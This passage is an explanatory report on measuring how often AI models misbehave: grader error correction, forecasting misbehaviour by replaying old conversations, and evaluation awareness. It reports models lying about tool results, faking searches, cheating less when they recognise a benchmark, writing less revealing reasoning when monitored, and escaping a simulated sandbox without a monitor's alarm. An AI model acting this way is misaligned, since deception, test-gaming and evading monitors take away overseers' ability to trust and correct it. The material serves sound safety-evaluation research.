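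The average residual can also be zero because errors cancel. For example, a grader that overrates long answers by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1 has an average residual of zero if both are equally common. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing residuals separately in ten score bands when such errors matter. With 200 labels spread evenly, each band gets 20, enough to detect an error of about 0.13.

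### When the raters and the answers both differ

Sometimes the only human labels come from people who don't represent the users, and leave out some kinds of answers. A company might pay young online workers to rate a health chatbot whose users are mostly older, and some workers may skip the most disturbing answers. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine two ways of correcting for these biases.

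One way is to train a model, μ, that predicts a person's rating from the answer, the person's characteristics and a grader's score, and then apply it to deployment. The grader gives its score while playing a persona, such as a rater of a certain age and education. The other way is to give each existing human rating a weight, α, which is larger if that combination of rater and answer is more common in deployment or if such raters often fail to finish. The combined estimate is

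θ = average of μ in deployment + average of α·(Y − μ) in the labelled data.

Suppose a chatbot's simple answers are harmful 5% of the time and its complex answers 20%. The labelled set is 90% simple answers, but deployment is half simple and half complex, so the true rate of harmful answers in deployment is 12.5%. If μ correctly predicts 5% for simple answers but wrongly predicts 10% for complex ones, its average prediction in deployment is 7.5%.

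Complex answers are five times as common in deployment as in the labelled set, so their weight is 5. They make up a tenth of the labelled set, and μ is 10 points too low for them. The second term is therefore 0.1 × 5 × 10, or 5 points, and the total is 12.5%. Without the weights, the correction would be 1 point. If μ had been right, the residuals would have averaged zero for both kinds of answer, so even wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

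Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. The remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two fairly good models can be enough even if neither is accurate enough alone.

Guerdan and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. DICES has human ratings of harmfulness, but for PRISM, GPT-5 supplied the ratings treated as human. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average as the amount of shift and the quality of the grader varied. RePPI is a version of PPI++ that first recalibrates the grader's scores.

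| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights built from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The better version learns each weight in one step, while the other divides one estimate by another, which can produce extreme values when the inputs are texts. Even the better version fell short of 95% on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings.

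Most of the persona scores were also artificial. The team made them by adding controlled errors to the reference ratings. On PRISM and DICES, coverage reached the intended level only when the scores had a correlation of at least 0.65 with those ratings. Real persona scores from GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on DICES, although several real models gave coverage similar to that of artificial scores with a correlation of 0.6.

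Landesberg and Narayan had less success with weights. They evaluated new systems by reweighting the base model's stored answers according to how likely each new system was to write them. This ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, because the base model rarely wrote the kind of answers the other systems wrote. Their doubly robust version did no better than plain CJE. Guerdan and colleagues make overlap easier to find by compressing each question and answer into 15 numbers, so that different texts can count as similar. However, a harmful answer and a harmless one may also get similar numbers.

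The method also assumes that the same kind of person would give the same kind of answer the same rating in both settings. Without ratings from deployment, nobody can test this. If a new model produces a kind of harm that the labelled set doesn't contain, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples, and the estimate depends on how well μ extrapolates.

### When the experts are unsure

Auditors treat reference labels as correct, but experts make mistakes and often disagree. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and experts recognise all of them but also call 1% of harmless answers harmful. About half of the "harmful" labels are then wrong. If the example grader's errors are independent of the experts', its measured sensitivity against those labels is 41%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

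Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the final benchmark kept only labels given with strong confidence. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was still only 77%.

Some disagreement arises because a question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters must choose one answer anyway. Consider two comments that raters must mark as toxic or not:

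- For the first comment, 40% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% accept both and choose at random.
- For the second, 55% think only "toxic" is reasonable and 45% think only "not toxic" is.

Suppose two comments each get 55% "toxic" votes, but 70% of raters would accept that label for the first and only 55% for the second. The difference matters to a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot recover this information unless the instructions give raters a way to express it, such as a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

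The format in which raters give their labels can change which grader looks best. The study covered 11 rating tasks and eight language models. On toxicity, when raters had to pick a single answer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When raters could select every reasonable answer, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

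In a transport audit, the same ambiguity can look like a failure of the grader. If 10% of answers are borderline, and the first team of experts labels them harmful but the second labels them harmless, the labelled rate of harmful answers falls by 10 points with no change in the model or the grader. Having the second team relabel some of the answers the first team labelled would reveal this. Clearer definitions help prevent it, and Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

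### Stress tests and grader design

A developer can look for some weaknesses before paying for new labels. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose damaging the inputs by increasing amounts and checking whether a model's accuracy falls. For text, they drop words and add typing errors. They then fit a straight line to accuracy against the amount of damage and test whether the line slopes downwards.

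Adding noise significantly reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks that used tables of numbers. Even without noise, the model tended to be less accurate on the tasks where noise made no difference. One explanation is that it was relying on shortcuts instead of the numbers.

The test needs labels to measure accuracy, but old labels are enough. Khomiakov and Frellsen caution that a pass applies only to the kinds of noise tested. A safety grader that only looks for alarming keywords would probably pass, because typing errors damage keywords too. The test also doesn't estimate the grader's error rates on a new model's answers.

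The design of the grader also matters. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of evaluations, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. In *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, a post for developers who use Anthropic's models, Martin (2026) recommends giving the grader a rubric of claims to check one by one instead of a scale from 1 to 5, and using a grader other than the model under test. GPT-4o-mini's inflated marks for its own programs support using a separate grader.

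Martin also notes that stronger models, and models given more time to think, should usually score higher. If they don't, the tasks may be ambiguous or the grader miscalibrated. This check needs no labels, but it suits tests of ability better than tests of safety, since a more capable model is not necessarily less harmful.

### Bounds when the error rates are uncertain

Without enough labels to pin down the error rates, a developer may still be able to put limits on them. Write f for the false-positive rate, 1 − q0. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is then (p − f)/(q1 − f), and it falls when either f or q1 rises, provided the measured rate lies between f and q1. The limits on the true rate are therefore

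lowest θ = (p − highest f) / (highest q1 − highest f),

highest θ = (p − lowest f) / (lowest q1 − lowest f).

The table applies these formulas to a low and a high measured rate.

| What is known about the grader | Measured rate 2.78% | Measured rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 60–90%, false-positive rate 2% | 0.9–1.3% | 20–31% |
| Sensitivity 80%, false-positive rate 1–2.5% | 0.4–2.3% | 23–24% |
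| Sensitivity 60–90%, false-positive rate 1–2.5% | 0.3–3.0% | 20–32% |

As in Fiedler's comparisons, the false-positive rate matters most when harm is rare, and sensitivity matters most when harm is common. These bounds leave out sampling error and rely on the assumed ranges being correct. If a new model's style raises the false-positive rate to 3.6%, a range that stops at 2.5% will give the wrong limits.

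The same reasoning can show how inaccurate a grader would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The rise from 2.78% to 4.34% at the start of this section could be entirely false if the false-positive rate had reached 3.6%. Ruling that out by measuring the false-positive rate directly would take about 720 labelled harmless answers from the new model.

Labelling only flagged answers takes less work. If 28 of 50 random flagged answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the share of correct flags is about 41% to 70%. Since 4.34% of all answers are flagged, the lower end of that interval implies that at least 1.8% of the new model's answers are harmful, compared with 1% for the old model. This lower limit holds whatever the grader's sensitivity and specificity are, because any harmful answers it missed would only raise the true rate.

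## Forecasting how often a released model will misbehave

A developer can pay experts to label a new model's answers after release, but by then users have already received the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to forecast before release how often a new model would misbehave. They had the new model continue conversations that people had held with an older model, and a grader counted the failures. After release, the same grader counted the failures in real traffic.

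### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and measure the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
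5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they reply. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates without seeing the real ones, and later worked out what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment, and nine cover misaligned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results.

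The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excludes business customers, the programming agent Codex and chats with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use. The method also simulates only one reply, although a new model may change how the rest of a conversation goes. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

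### How close the forecasts were

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flags per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
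| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's rates. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

Across the 60 pairs of predicted and real rates in all three forecasts, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Even a crude forecast would do well on both measures, because some categories are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's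 rates would continue. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods.

Williams and colleagues tested formally whether the simulation beat this simple assumption. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of flags that later occurred. If the real flag rate is p and the forecast is f times p, the penalty is approximately

p·(f − 1 − ln f).

Because the penalty is proportional to p, common categories count for far more than rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and its penalty was larger than the one for calculator hacking, where the forecast was off by a factor of 21. It was also about 40 times the penalty for extremism, where the forecast was 3.5 times too low.

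On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than the old rates (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). The old rates did much better on fabricated facts and the simulation did much better on lying about tools, but these differences nearly cancelled. Most of the remaining gap came from calculator hacking. Because these three categories largely determined the average, the test is weak evidence about the other 17.

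The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the other 9. However, the old rate is easy to beat in those 11 categories because it is by definition at least 1.5-fold off. A developer also does not know before release which categories will change that much.

A developer may only want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. To test how well the simulation predicts this, the team compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its published safety results, but they cover only nine of the content categories. Across the three releases, the real rate in these categories changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across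 all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the prompts could not predict any change. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to say how much better.

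### Forecasts amended after release

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and tests publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

They then found two mistakes. One was an error in the code for the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it improved those estimates. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This typing error had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. The table gives the p-values at each stage, and a low value favours the simulation.

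| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method because the team made them before seeing the results. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

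### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, for example in how its tools behave, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to real rate is then the product of two ratios:

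- conversation mix: the simulated rate in GPT-5.2's conversations, divided by the simulated rate in GPT-5.4's own;
- environment: the simulated rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, divided by its real rate.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been only about 2.5-fold off, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed it, and if they are right about the cause, later forecasts should have fewer errors this large.

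This breakdown covers only GPT-5.4, and the conversations seem to have mattered more in an earlier failure. The simulation got the direction wrong for only one of the 13 large changes, which was sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 38 in GPT-5.1's conversations and about 100 in its own. Users may have been asking for different things, or GPT-5.2's earlier replies may have led the conversations toward sexual content.

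Rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have been better.

### What the grader adds at a few cases per 100,000

All the rates in these comparisons are flag rates from the same grader, so even a perfect environment score would show only that the simulation reproduces the real flag rate. It would not show how many of the flags are correct. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and neither part of the error breakdown compares flags with reference labels.

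This leaves much uncertain for rare categories. The grader flagged GPT-5.4 for self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. By the earlier bound on false positives, it wrongly flags at most about 3.7 in 100,000 harmless replies, so all the flags could be false. At this rate, 700,000 conversations, roughly the number in the GPT-5.4 sample, would produce 26 flags, which a few experts could read in a day. If they confirmed 13, the true rate in the sample would be at least 1.9 per 100,000. Finding the cases the grader missed would take far more reading, as it would at MagicSchool.

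Chance also matters more when cases are few. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, which is only two or three flags in a simulation of 200,000 replies. With three flags, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, almost reaching the real rate of 4.6. So chance could explain most of why this forecast was 3.5 times too low.

### Old public chats as a substitute

Only OpenAI can sample recent ChatGPT conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, the team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Each of the newer models wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations.

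For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add GPT-5 and the older o3, for a total of five models. Across these models, WildChat's rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, and 95% of predictions were within about 11-fold of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. When they ranked the five models within each category, the average rank correlation was 0.57. The old chats also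 revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about its real rate, although the models in the original chats did not do this.

WildChat did worst on six categories related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories, but an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures cannot use the same measure, so a few extreme ratios may have inflated the 37-fold figure. WildChat's weakness here is still unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

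Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This close agreement is surprising because Petri tests for severe misconduct in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary quality, such as how often a model invents facts. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may be biased towards OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

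### When the grader reads the model's reasoning

In the misalignment categories, the grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply, and some definitions depend on the reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not.

Suppose a model fabricates facts in 400 of every 100,000 replies and admits it in its reasoning 80% of the time. A grader that flags every reply with an admission, and no others, would flag 320. The next model fabricates just as often but admits it only 40% of the time, so the grader would flag 160. A simulation would correctly forecast the 160 flags that the grader finds in real traffic, but the developer would wrongly conclude that fabrication had halved.

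When a flag rate falls between models, the cause may be better behaviour, a changed grader or less revealing reasoning. Regrading the old model's replies with the current grader removes the effect of any change to the grader. To separate the other two causes, experts could check the facts in random replies from both models without looking at the reasoning. If false statements are as common as before, the new model's reasoning has probably just become less revealing.

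In one of the 20 categories, the grader flags a reply if the model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. This rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 2.7. But GPT-5.4 may have recognised tests as often as GPT-5.2 did and written about it less, so the accurate forecast doesn't show that it recognised them less often.

The researchers also hid the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat experiment. Since the replies were the same, any change in the flags came from what the grader could see. The table gives the average error in the misalignment categories.

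| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Grader sees the reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Grader does not see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

The loss was small on average and not statistically significant for the three models. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as certain. This behavior is hard to detect from the reply alone.

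Graders may lose this information with newer models, even when the developer shares the full reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, without any written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

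Monitoring only a model's actions can also be unreliable. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try (64% of all runs for Mythos 5.2), and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. They still show that a monitor's record with older models can poorly predict how much it will miss with a newer one.

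### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model guess whether a conversation was real or a test. They also used one monitor to detect reasoning that explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation, and another to detect any reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

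| | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment evaluation | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76% |
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. The copy classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones, so its J as a detector of simulations was roughly zero. Traditional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as an exam-like style or a request for a file called solution.py.

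Newer models may be better at recognising tests. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. This figure is the share of test transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. But rates can also fall. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found explicit mentions of alignment evaluations in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These percentages come from different measures and tests, so they do not show which company's models recognise tests most often.

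A forecast depends on how much the behaviour changes. As cheema points out, Anthropic's figures do not show whether awareness of being tested makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

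peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a large effect from a single sentence. The task tempted models to cheat, and the sentence stated that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task that peralice chose because it was likely to show an effect.

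In peralice's data, the difference between tests and real use varied from model to model, so a developer could not have used one model's difference to correct the estimate for another. Fable 5.1 cheated about 1.08 times as often without the sentence as with it. Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time with the sentence, so applying the same ratio would have predicted 7.5% without it, but the actual rate was 34%.

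### Simulated tools and how to measure realism

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because an agent may edit files, search the web and run programs hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last step, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these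 aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the runs apart.

The 11.6% shows that GPT-5.4 could spot a crude simulation, so it was not guessing in every case. But a stronger model might notice what GPT-5.4 missed, and the simulated runs might differ from real ones in ways that affect behaviour without looking unrealistic. A more direct check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in simulation, the rates matched those in its real work to within the margin of error.

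*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a similar measure, the realism win rate. This is how often a grader shown a test transcript and a real one mistakes the test for the real one. In 50 tests of whether a model cheats on programming tasks, adding real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic versions. Either realism mattered little to this model or the tests were still not realistic enough to change its behaviour.

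Some scenarios look like tests even in realistic surroundings. In scenarios that included news of the model's imminent shutdown, the win rate was near zero even with real resources, and rewriting the scenario as well raised it only to 19.3%. The grader also tended to rate real conversations as more test-like when users asked for something harmful. A developer who keeps only the most realistic-looking cases would therefore tend to discard the harmful requests that the test was meant to cover.

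The win rate has the same weaknesses as other measures that rely on a grader comparing two texts. Menon showed models the same pairs in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the test transcript more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when that transcript came second, and the stronger Opus 4.5 did so 7 to 9 points more often. With the order balanced, test transcripts still won 28% to 45% of Sonnet's comparisons. But when Sonnet rated each transcript alone, every test transcript scored below every real one, which implies a win rate of zero. There were only ten transcripts of each kind, but the choice between rating them alone or in pairs changed the win rate by more than real resources did in the study by Kissane and colleagues.

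### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one such failure, while a billion conversations would contain about 100.

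The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind was more common than about 3 in 100,000, the rate at which 20 cases would be expected. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search finds any kind that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for the second assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That behaviour was fairly common, and the search might miss a subtler one even if it were just as common.

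Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting for the bias. Suppose a filter selects one conversation in 1,000, and the selected conversations contain all the one-in-ten-million failures. The failure rate among them is one in 10,000, so a million simulated replies would contain about 100 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate.

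This also raises the share of the grader's flags that are real failures. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a random sample has 100 false flags for every real failure, while the filtered sample has ten for every 100 real failures. However, the grader may well make more mistakes on suspicious-looking conversations.

The estimate leaves out any failure in conversations that the filter rejects. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as control a user's computer, the old conversations may contain no situation where the new failure could occur. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend other tests for such risks. Even for familiar situations, a simulation with no flags sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. If none of a million random replies is flagged, the flag rate could still be as high as 3 in a million at the 95% confidence level.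 If the grader catches only half of such failures, the true rate could be as high as 6 in a million, or 6,000 failures in a billion replies.
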